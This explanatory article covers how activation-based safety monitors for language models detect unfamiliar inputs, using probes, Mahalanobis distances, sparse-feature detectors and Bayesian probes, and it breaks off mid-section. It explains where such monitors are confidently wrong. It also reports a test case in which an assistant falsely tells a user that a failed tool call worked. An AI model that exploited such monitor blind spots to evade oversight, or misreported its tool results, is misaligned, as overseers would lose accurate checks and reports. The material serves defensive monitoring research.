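# Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a model's internal activations

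## What is an activation monitor, and why can it be confidently wrong?

An activation monitor is a detector that takes a neural network's internal activations as input, returns a score, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Developers of large language models build these monitors to catch dangerous inputs and outputs, such as deceptive behaviour by the model or requests for help with cyberattacks. They fit a monitor on a limited set of examples, called the reference set, and then run it on traffic that may contain kinds of input the set doesn't cover. The monitor can give such an input a score close to 0 or 1, which indicates high confidence, and still be wrong. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, a field that originally focused largely on image classifiers, look for ways to recognise these unfamiliar inputs.

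### Activations and probes

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and outputs a new list for the next layer. The list a layer outputs for a given input is its activation. A list of d numbers also marks a point in a space of d dimensions, so researchers often describe activations in terms of directions and distances. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate activation for every token at every layer. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 activations, each several thousand numbers long.

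Nobody designed the individual numbers in an activation to mean anything. To measure what an activation contains, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer of an image-recognition network. The paper called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, because a probe takes a reading at one place without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, a probe on the raw input got 99% of images wrong, while a probe near the final layer got 31% wrong. The later layers cannot add information about the image, but they put information from the pixels into a form that a linear classifier can use.

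A safety probe works the same way, with "harmful" and "harmless" in place of image categories. The developer collects texts and labels each one 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The developer then runs every text through the model, records the activations at one layer, often near the middle, and reduces them to a single vector a per text, for example by averaging over tokens. The probe has one weight for each number in the activation, which together form a vector w, plus a constant b. Its score is

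score(a) = sigmoid(w·a + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·a is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight. This sum can be any number. The sigmoid converts it to a score between 0 and 1, so people tend to read the score as the probability that the text is harmful.

Training searches for the w and b that minimise a penalty called cross-entropy. The penalty is −log(score) for a harmful example and −log(1 − score) for a harmless one, so a harmful text gets a penalty of about 0.01 if it scores 0.99 and about 4.6 if it scores 0.01. For a linear probe this is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum. But every term in the penalty comes from an example in the reference set, so training doesn't directly constrain the score for any other input.

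Probes are popular largely because they add little computation. The model already computes its activations to produce an answer, so the only extra step is running the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking every conversation with a second language model could double the cost of the service if the checker were as capable as the model it checks. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI also uses activation probes, as the bottom layer of the internal monitoring system described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, is becoming a less complete record of what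 the model computes. This makes access to the model's internals more valuable.

### How researchers score a monitor

A monitor can flag a harmless input or miss a harmful one. At a fixed threshold, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and recall is the share of harmful inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the monitor misses fewer harmful inputs but flags more harmless ones.

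Researchers commonly set the threshold to give an FPR of 1% and then report recall. A large service would still raise 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless conversations. The 1% also applies only to the kind of harmless data used to set the threshold. If users start sending a new kind of harmless text, the actual rate may be far higher.

A third measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example, here a harmful input, scores higher than a random negative one. A perfect monitor gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still have poor recall at the strict thresholds that matter in practice. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) describes probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The leading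 probe design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. But at a 1% FPR, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier.

### In and out of distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the reference set, meaning roughly the same source with the same mix of content. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A rare input can still be ID. For example, if the reference set contains a few very odd conversations, another of the same sort would be ID too.

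*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two types of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the same labels still apply, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives cartoons of them. In a semantic shift, the inputs include something the classifier has no label for, such as an airplane. The paper also distinguishes near out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which resemble the old ones in some respects, from far OOD inputs, which are more distinct.

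These terms come from image classification and fit safety monitoring a little awkwardly. A harmful request translated into another language is a covariate shift. A form of deception that did not exist when the developer built the reference set is closer to a semantic shift. It still has a correct label, "harmful", but no reference example with that label resembled it.

The evidence on how much such shifts hurt performance is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them largely on real ones, including medical notes and mental-health discussions. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models. Adding as few as 32 examples from the target setting still improved them significantly, so the shift had reduced their performance somewhat. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, a change that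 commercial products encounter every day. New probe designs helped with length, but jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) remained a problem.

The size of the shift probably explains part of the disagreement. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, using the same amount of training data each time but making it progressively less like the test data. On the paper's measure, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For short answers, a simple probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.63 in-distribution, 0.46 when the training mix left out the test dataset but included others, and 0.32 when the training data was a single dataset from a different task. For long answers, the score fell from 0.32 in-distribution to 0.03 at the mildest shift.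 This result depends partly on how answers are graded. When a language model graded them, the long-answer score at the same shift was 0.14.

These probes predict correctness rather than harm, so the numbers do not apply directly to safety monitors, but the cause that Stacey and colleagues found may also apply to them. Linear probes could still do well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The activations therefore still contained the relevant information after the shift, but they encoded it differently, so the old weights no longer picked it out.

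### A probe in two dimensions

A probe can go wrong without any drop in confidence. Suppose, for example, that a layer's activation has only two numbers. In the reference set, the harmful examples all lie near (1, 0) and the harmless ones near (−1, 0). Training has produced w = (2, 0) and b = 0, so the score is sigmoid(2 × the first number) and the second number has no effect.

| Activation | w·a + b | Score | Distance from the nearest cluster |
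|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 10 | 0.99995 | 4 |
| (−5, 0) | −10 | 0.00005 | 4 |
| (1, 50) | 2 | 0.88 | 50 |

The point (1, 0) is a typical harmful example, and 0.88 is a reasonable score for it. No training example lies near (5, 0), yet its score is more extreme than any typical example's. Moving outward along the probe's direction always raises confidence, whether or not there is training data there. The same happens on the harmless side, where (−5, 0) scores low enough to pass as safe under almost any threshold.

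The point (1, 50) is much farther from the data than any other point in the table, yet it gets exactly the same score as a typical harmful example. In a real layer with, say, 4,000 dimensions, a linear probe's score varies along only one direction, so an input can be unusual along any of the other 3,999 without affecting the score.

The weight of 0 on the second number is also close to arbitrary. That number is always near zero in the reference set, so probes with w = (2, 0.1) or w = (2, −0.1) would fit the examples almost equally well. But at (1, 50), the score is 0.999 with a second weight of 0.1, 0.88 with 0, and 0.05 with −0.1. We can't tell from the training data which score is right, and a single probe's score doesn't show that uncertainty.

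More flexible probes can have the same defect. Many are small neural networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks have this defect. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and is a linear function within each one. If an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, αx eventually stays in one region. From there on, the network acts like a linear classifier, and the gap between its outputs for different classes keeps growing, so its confidence in one of the classes tends to 1.

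The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no region gives two classes identical weights, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition. For the linear probe above, the exception is the direction it ignores. A point exactly along that direction, such as (0, 50), scores 0.5 however far out it is, but scaling (1, 50) by five gives (5, 250), which scores 0.99995. Rescaling the final scores, a common fix for overconfident classifiers, does not solve the problem.

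The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, and the activations that a real language model can produce are limited too. So the theorem does not show that any particular strange prompt will get an extreme score, but it does show that we can't rely on a ReLU probe to become less confident as its inputs get stranger. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which do become less confident. These networks compute their output from the distance between an input and each training example, and they assign nearly equal probability to every class when the input is far from all the examples.

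### Two kinds of uncertainty

Both (1, 0) and (1, 50) score 0.88, but the remaining 0.12 of doubt means something different in each case. There are plenty of examples near (1, 0). If about 12% of the texts that produce such activations are harmless, collecting more of them won't change the score. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real ambiguity in the label. Cybersecurity has a lot of it because, as Kramár and colleagues note, harmful requests there closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their systems.

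At (1, 50) there are no examples, and a few labelled ones could move the score anywhere. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrives. A probe's score can at best express aleatoric uncertainty, so a score near 0.5 is not a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Familiar but ambiguous inputs also get scores near 0.5, and unfamiliar inputs often get confident scores. Li and colleagues make this argument about image classifiers. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier can give a confident score to a picture of an airplane that shares some feature with one of the two animals.

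### Unfamiliar to what?

An input to a monitored language model can be unfamiliar relative to three different datasets. The first is the model's pretraining data, the huge body of text from which it learned to predict the next token. The second is its post-training data, the smaller set of examples and feedback that the developer used to shape its behaviour, including what it refuses to do. The third is the monitor's own reference set, which is usually much smaller than either. For example, a conversation in Swahili may be well covered by the pretraining data but unlike anything in an English-only reference set.

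The reliability of the monitor's score depends most on the reference set, because its examples determined the monitor's weights. The other two also matter, because they shaped the model that computes the activations. A model that has learned Swahili well may represent a harmful request in Swahili much as it represents the English version, and the monitor would then work on that request without having been trained on any Swahili examples.

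This makes it hard to test monitors on inputs that are truly new. Commercial and open safety classifiers have already been trained on vast safety datasets, and an outside researcher cannot easily find a type of failure that those datasets lack. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) got around this by training their own guard models, which are separate language models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They trained them on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out seven known types of failure, then tested them on those seven. They acknowledge that the failures were not new relative to pretraining, but argue that a guard model learns which behaviour counts as bad from its later training, so the gaps that matter are those in the later training.

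In one of the seven test sets, an assistant tries to use an external tool, the call fails or the tool does not exist, and the assistant tells the user that everything worked. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and were labeled "safe". A guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, had in effect learned that tool calls are safe. It caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind at a 1% false positive rate, but flagged only 0.6% of the conversations in which the assistant lied about the tool. That is lower than the rate at which it flagged harmless conversations, so on this failure it did worse than flagging at random.

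A guard model estimates whether a conversation is unsafe, which is a separate question from whether it resembles the reference set. A request for bomb-making instructions is unsafe but familiar, while a recipe in Swahili may be unfamiliar but safe. Feng and colleagues propose flagging a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar. This causes false alarms on harmless unfamiliar conversations, but a developer who has checked a batch of them can add them to the reference set. The method needs a separate unfamiliarity score that rises as inputs become less like the reference set. In the two-dimensional example, the last column of the table could be used as this score: it is 0 for (1, 0) and 50 for (1, 50), while the probe's score is 0.88 for both.

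## How can a monitor measure distance from the activations it was fitted on?

The simplest unfamiliarity score is the straight-line distance from a new activation to the mean of the reference activations. This score treats every direction alike, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a shift of two units can be routine in one direction and unprecedented in another. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by dividing the shift in each direction by the reference set's spread in that direction. It needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, and many other distance scores were designed to fix one of its weaknesses.

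### The Mahalanobis distance step by step

A developer builds the score in four steps:

1. Reduce each reference text to one vector a at a chosen layer, as for a probe, by averaging over tokens or keeping only the last one.
2. Compute the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each number in the activation, and the other entries measure how pairs of numbers vary together.
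3. For a new input, compute d(a) = sqrt((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).
4. Raise an alarm if d(a) passes a threshold, such as the distance that 99% of reference texts left out of step 2 stay below.

Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers with mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The formula divides each number by its standard deviation before combining them.

| Activation | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
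|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 / 2 = 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 |

By straight-line distance, (4, 0) is the more unusual of the two points. The Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because 4 is a fairly ordinary value for the first number, while 2 is an extreme value for the second. If the numbers are correlated, the same calculation works along rotated axes. The squared distance is still the sum, over all directions, of the squared shift divided by the variance in that direction.

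The score also has a reading in terms of probability. A Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, with mean μ and covariance Σ has the density

p(a) = C · exp(−d(a)² / 2),

where C is the same for every input. Taking logarithms gives −log p(a) = d(a)²/2 − log C. The squared distance is therefore the negative log density, up to a factor of two and a constant, and ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the Gaussian. In the example, the squared distances are 4 and 16, so the density at (0, 2) is e⁻⁶ times the density at (4, 0), or about 400 times lower. (A closely related expression appears in the variance of a Bayesian linear probe.)

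The threshold has to come from data, because distances grow with the number of dimensions. The average squared distance over the reference set equals the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions a typical reference text lies about 64 units from the mean. A rule such as "flag anything beyond three standard deviations" would flag nearly everything. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022), a paper on unfamiliar inputs to text generators, sets thresholds from familiar data alone, since developers rarely have examples of the unfamiliar inputs their system will receive. Its thresholds let at least 80% of the familiar data pass. A monitor on a large service would need to pass far more.

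### From image classifiers to transformers

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) is the basis for much of the work on activations. The researchers computed a separate mean for each image class and one covariance matrix for all classes, then scored an image by its distance to the nearest class mean. They tested a network trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, on photographs of house numbers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the network's own confidence detected 32% of the house numbers and distance alone detected 55%. Detection rose to 96% when they combined distances from several layers and changed each image slightly to move it towards the nearest class mean before scoring it. Changing the input this way has no simple counterpart in text,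 because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount.

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021), Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues applied the method to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained RoBERTa, an early language model, to sort requests to a dialogue assistant by intent, then tested it on requests that matched none of the known intents. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents, the distance had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the model's own confidence. (Here and below, unfamiliar inputs count as the positives unless stated otherwise.) Some of the remaining errors came from wrong labels, and others from requests that resembled a known intent. For example, the detector accepted a request to read a text message because the dataset had an intent for sending them.

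Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the result to the training, which had pulled requests with the same intent into tight, separate clusters. This is a favourable setting for measuring distance. General-purpose language models are not trained to sort their inputs into a monitor's categories, so their activations may form much messier groups.

### Too few examples for the covariance

A covariance matrix for 4,096-dimensional activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A set of 1,000 examples can vary in at most 999 directions, so the estimated variance in the other 3,097 is zero and the formula divides by zero. With slightly more examples than dimensions, the smallest variance estimates are still far too low, and noise in those directions dominates the score.

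The most common remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one, for example by adding a small constant λ to the variance in every direction. How much shrinkage is needed depends on the amount of data. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) estimated a single covariance matrix from well over 100,000 safe examples, and the smallest λ they tried worked best on all six of their language models. When they split the examples into clusters and estimated a matrix for each cluster, most models did best with the largest λ they tried. With the smallest λ, AUROC fell to between 0.56 and 0.81.

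Another option is to drop some directions. *Igeood* (2022), a paper on image classifiers, replaces the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which skips every direction with zero variance. This avoids division by zero, but an input that differs from the reference set only in the skipped directions gets no penalty. A developer can also project the activations onto the directions where the reference set varies most and compute the distance there. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector that reads a language model's activations as it generates text, combines projection with shrinkage.

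*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) uses a form of data depth, a score that doesn't need a covariance matrix. The method projects the new input and the reference set onto many random directions. In each direction, it finds the share of reference examples on either side of the input and keeps the smaller share. The score is the average of these smaller shares, which is close to 0.5 for an input in the middle of the data and 0 for one outside the data in every direction. In tests of 51,000 configurations, the method beat earlier ones by more than three points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). It also averages the activations over all layers, so the gain may not come from the depth score alone.

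### More than one cluster

A single Gaussian has only one centre, which is a problem if the reference set has several clusters. In the two-dimensional probe example, the harmful texts lay near (1, 0) and the harmless ones near (−1, 0). Their joint mean is (0, 0), so a new input there gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero and is rated as familiar as possible, even though no reference example lies nearby.

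If the examples have labels, a developer can fit one Gaussian per class, as Lee and colleagues did. But a label such as "harmless" covers recipes, legal questions and computer code, which probably don't form one cluster. Darrin and colleagues point out that text generation has no natural set of classes, and they found that assuming a single cluster fails there. To find clusters in unlabelled data, a developer can fit a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the density as a weighted sum of several Gaussians. The score is the negative log of that sum.

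Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of the data. They score an input by its distance to, say, the tenth-closest reference example, so the monitor must store the reference set and search it for every input. The same distance can be normal in a sparse region but suspicious next to a tight cluster. The local outlier factor adjusts for this by comparing the density of reference examples around the input with the density around its neighbours.

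Neither the Mahalanobis distance nor the nearest-neighbour score is consistently better. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested both in *AP-OOD* on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles, using other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as the unfamiliar inputs. With activations from the input text, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.88 and the nearest-neighbour score 0.80. With activations from the generated summary, the nearest-neighbour score was slightly better, averaging 0.88 against 0.86. The kind of unfamiliar input mattered much more than the choice of method. On input activations, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.998 for chat dialogues but only 0.69 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, which resemble BBC articles more closely.

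### Shared background variation

The Mahalanobis distance does poorly on such near-OOD inputs partly because it adds up contributions from every direction. Suppose a Gaussian reference set has 1,000 directions unrelated to what makes an input unfamiliar. Together they add about 1,000 to any input's squared distance, and this total typically varies by about 45 from one input to the next. Being five standard deviations from the mean in one other direction adds only about 25, which is hard to detect against that variation.

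Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in an image classifier. Unfamiliar images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions they looked like familiar ones, but those directions still made up a large part of the score. The proposed fix, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background term:

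relative score = (smallest d_k(a)² over the classes k) − d_0(a)².

Here d_k is the distance to class k, and d_0 is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the data without labels. Directions where the classes don't differ contribute almost equally to d_k and d_0, so those contributions cancel. Directions that separate the classes contribute less to d_0, because the overall variance there is larger than the variance within a class, so subtracting d_0 leaves most of the signal. The score compares how probable the input is under its best class with how probable it is under the single Gaussian.

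On the image task, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81. On CLINC150, it rose from 0.75 to 0.92 with BERT, a language model, before any training on the intents. Once Ren and colleagues trained BERT on the intents, both versions scored about 0.98. They conjecture that this training removes most of the irrelevant variation, leaving little to subtract. A monitor on a general-purpose language model is probably closer to the untrained case. The method needs more than one class, because with only one the two terms are identical and the score is always zero. A developer without labels would need a second, broader dataset as the background.

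*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting the covariance matrix improved detection of near-OOD images with both the plain and the relative distance.

### When the ranking runs backwards

A distance score can also be worse than chance. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) used nine numbers per text to summarise how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer. He fitted a Mahalanobis-style distance on ordinary tweets and tested it on hateful ones of similar length. The distance had an AUROC of 0.444, so it tended to rank the hateful tweets as more familiar than the ordinary ones. The nine numbers contained relevant information, since a linear classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644.

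This happens because a group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre from the reference mean plus the group's spread around that centre. In nine dimensions, ordinary texts average a squared distance of about 9, nearly all of it from spread. An unfamiliar group with its centre at a squared distance of 2 but a spread of only 5 averages 7. The hateful tweets showed this pattern, with a centre farther from the reference mean but a smaller spread. When Saghir artificially increased the group's spread to match that of the ordinary tweets, AUROC rose to 0.545.

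Reversing the sign of the score would not solve the problem, because the same distance ranked spam and jailbreaks in the right order. Using a nearest-neighbour score may not solve it either, since a ten-neighbour distance also ranked inputs in the wrong order on a test with ironic tweets. The effect seems to be specific to certain kinds of text, as ten further evaluations produced no other clear reversal. Toxic and ironic tweets are also fairly mild examples of unfamiliar input. Still, a developer can't assume that unfamiliar inputs will lie farther from the activations the monitor was fitted on.

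### Scores built on sparse features

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the number of dimensions that matter by representing the activations differently. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Its training penalises reconstruction error and the total size of the features, so it learns to use only a few at a time. For Llama 3 8B, the autoencoder turned 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, with an average of 66 active per input.

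The paper's central claim is that similar inputs share most of their active features, a property it calls local sparsity. If so, a detector would need to model only a few dimensions within a group of similar inputs. On Llama 3 8B, 22 directions captured 90% of the variance in a typical cluster's most frequent features, compared with 72 for all features across the whole safe set.

The simpler of the paper's two detectors, FreqMask-KM, groups the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters by their features and selects the 25 to 400 features most often active across the whole safe set. To score a new input, it finds the nearest cluster centre and adds up the absolute differences from that centre over the selected features. The other detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate selection of features for each cluster and, on most models, a small adjustment to the autoencoder. Its score is the error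 in reconstructing the activation from the selected features.

Chen and colleagues fitted these detectors and several standard ones on safe examples only, then tested whether they flagged harmful requests, hateful text and jailbreak attacks. The table shows each detector's average result over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, with unsafe inputs counted as positives. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of the safe data. Deep SVDD trains a network to map safe inputs close to a single point, and CVDD does the same with several points.

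| Method | AUROC | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| One-class SVM | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CVDD | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Linear probe trained on unsafe examples | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The sparse methods did well, but only slightly better than much older ones. The plain Mahalanobis distance came within 0.02 of the best average AUROC, and a Gaussian mixture nearly matched LearnedMask-LoRA on both measures. The linear probe did far better than all of them, but it was trained on labelled examples of the unsafe categories in the test, an advantage it would lose on a new type of harm. Chen and colleagues also chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to compute, so a developer with only safe data might get worse results.

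The evidence for local sparsity as the explanation is mixed. Moving CVDD from raw activations to sparse features raised its average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.81, so the change of representation helped that method. But a version of FreqMask-KM that selects the most frequent features separately for each cluster, which follows the theory more closely, averaged only 0.79. Which features were active also indicated little about whether an input was safe, because safe and unsafe inputs within a cluster activated almost exactly the same features and differed in how strongly they activated them.

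Like other unfamiliarity scores, these detectors flag new kinds of harmless text. With its threshold set to flag 5% of familiar safe examples, FreqMask-KM flagged 12% to 92% of the text from two harmless datasets it had not been fitted on, depending on the model. These flags are false alarms for a harm detector, though arguably correct for an unfamiliarity score. Chen and colleagues reduced the rate to at most 4.1% by rescaling the score within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,000) and 1% of the new harmless ones. This worked because the unsafe and the new harmless inputs were concentrated in different clusters. However, the labelled examples came from the same datasets as the test, so the result doesn't show how well the rescaled score would work on other unfamiliar topics.

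### Choosing tokens and layers

Every score in this section depends on which activations the developer feeds into it. Averaging over tokens is common, but it can erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text averages to about (0, 0), so no score based on the average can distinguish them. They instead learn which tokens to weight most heavily. On the summarisation task, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, their method accepted 5% of unfamiliar inputs, compared with 28% for the best earlier method. On a translation task, the share fell only from 77% to 70%.

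*VLA-FAIL* (2026), a study of models that control robots, computes a Mahalanobis distance at each token position and takes the largest, so a single strange token is enough to raise an alarm. In ordinary text, longer documents are more likely to contain such a token, so the false positive rate may rise with length. Length can also make a detector look better than it is. One score that Saghir tested separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but only 0.530 among messages of similar length.

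The best layer for measuring distance depends on what makes the input unfamiliar. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, studied networks that diagnose chest X-rays. They first added artificial marks to the images and measured the distance after every operation in the network. Grey squares were easiest to detect in the early layers, while white rings were easiest to detect at a different depth. Weighting the layers to detect one kind of mark made the other harder to detect.

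Real differences gave the same result. One network was trained on scans without medical devices, then given scans showing pacemakers. Another was trained only on men's scans, then given women's. At the last hidden layer, where researchers often measure distance, AUROC was only 0.57 for pacemakers and 0.56 for women's scans. It rose to 0.75 and 0.72 at the best point for each, but those points were at different depths.

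Language models show similar variation. For jailbreak attacks on Llama 3 8B, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.80 at layer 24, 0.96 at layer 25 and 0.79 at layer 28. Chen and colleagues kept the other settings they had chosen for layer 25 when they tested other layers, which may explain part of the difference. But on Gemma 4 26B, layer 25, which they had chosen in advance, scored only 0.83, while layer 12 scored 0.96.

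A developer can't pick the best layer for a kind of input that nobody has seen yet. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore suggest running several detectors at different depths and flagging an input if any of them flags it. Four detectors reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar scans) of 71%, compared with 68% for the best weighted combination of layers. They tuned the thresholds on the same kinds of unfamiliar scan that they tested, so this result is an upper bound. Extra detectors also add false alarms, because four with an FPR of 1% each can together flag up to 4% of harmless inputs. Averaging the activations across layers, as Colombo and colleagues do, needs only one threshold but can hide an anomaly confined to one layer.

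## How does a Bayesian probe express its own ignorance?

A Bayesian probe measures how much uncertainty the reference set leaves about the probe's output, whereas a Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an activation is, regardless of that output. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, several weight vectors fitted the training data almost equally well but gave the activation (1, 50) very different scores. Ordinary training keeps only one weight vector, while Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over all of them, called the posterior. The spread of their outputs at a new activation can then serve as an unfamiliarity score.

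### The posterior over weights

The arithmetic is simplest for linear regression, so suppose the probe predicts a number, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, instead of a probability. The developer assumes that each label equals w·a plus random noise with variance σ². The developer also chooses a prior, a distribution for the weights before any data arrives. Here it is a bell curve around zero with variance τ² for each weight. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, analyse the same model. Its posterior is a Gaussian with covariance

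Σ_post = (XᵀX / σ² + I / τ²)⁻¹,

where X has one row for each reference activation and I is the identity matrix. The expression in brackets is the precision, the inverse of the variance. The prior contributes 1/τ² in every direction, and each reference example adds precision along the direction in which its activation points.

At a new activation a, the variance of w·a is aᵀΣ_post a, called the latent variance. The predictive variance of the label is aᵀΣ_post a + σ², where the latent variance is the epistemic part and σ² is the aleatoric part.

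Suppose the reference set has 50 harmful examples at (1, 0) and 50 harmless ones at (−1, 0), with σ² and τ² both equal to 1. The examples add 100 to the precision of the first weight and nothing to the second's. The prior adds 1 to each, giving precisions of 101 and 1, so the posterior variances are 1/101 and 1. The posterior mean of the weights is about (0.99, 0).

| Activation | Average output | Latent variance | Standard deviation |
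|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.99 | 1/101 ≈ 0.01 | 0.1 |
| (5, 0) | 4.95 | 25/101 ≈ 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1, 5) | 0.99 | 1/101 + 25 ≈ 25 | 5 |

The outputs at (1, 0) and (1, 5) are the same, but the second has a standard deviation of 5, so its sign is uncertain. Another 100 examples at the same two training inputs would halve the variance at (1, 0) but leave the variance at (1, 5) almost unchanged, because those examples contain no information about the second weight.

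No training example lies near (5, 0), yet the output there is almost ten standard deviations above zero. The formula assumes that the relationship between activations and labels is linear everywhere, so examples at (±1, 0) count as good evidence about (5, 0). If the relationship bends somewhere between 1 and 5, the latent variance doesn't include the resulting error.

### Why the latent variance is close to a Mahalanobis distance

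The latent variance can be rewritten to show its relationship to the distance in the previous section. Let n be the number of reference examples and let S = XᵀX / n, the average of aaᵀ over the reference set. Then

Σ_post = (σ²/n) (S + λI)⁻¹, where λ = σ² / (nτ²).

As n grows, λ becomes negligible compared with the values in S, provided that the reference set varies in every direction. This leaves

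Σ_post ≈ (σ²/n) S⁻¹, and therefore latent variance ≈ (σ²/n) aᵀS⁻¹a.

The squared Mahalanobis distance, (a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ), has the same form, except that it measures both the activation and the spread from the mean μ instead of from zero (S = Σ + μμᵀ). A probe normally has a constant b as well, and the developer can include it by appending a 1 to every activation. With ample data, the latent variance then becomes

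(σ²/n) (1 + d(a)²),

where d(a) is the Mahalanobis distance. The two scores now rank all inputs in the same order.

A Bayesian linear probe therefore has most of the weaknesses of a single-Gaussian distance score, such as rating an input halfway between two clusters as very familiar. Σ_post doesn't depend on the labels, so a deception probe and a cyberattack probe that share a reference set, prior and noise variance would give the same latent variance as each other for any given input.

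The Bayesian version has two practical advantages. First, λ, the same small constant that developers add to a covariance matrix as shrinkage, follows from the model's assumptions and declines automatically as data arrives. In directions with no data, the posterior variance is τ², so the formula never divides by zero. The developer still has to choose τ², so the amount of uncertainty in those directions is largely an assumption. Second, the latent variance is in the same units as the probe's output, so a developer can compare the two to check whether the uncertainty is large enough to change the verdict.

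### Gaussian process probes

*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) introduces a Bayesian probe for classification that measures both kinds of uncertainty. The probe uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The kernel, k(a, a′), determines how strongly a function's values at two activations a and a′ are correlated. A labelled example changes the distribution most at activations similar to its own, as measured by the kernel.

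The method works as follows:

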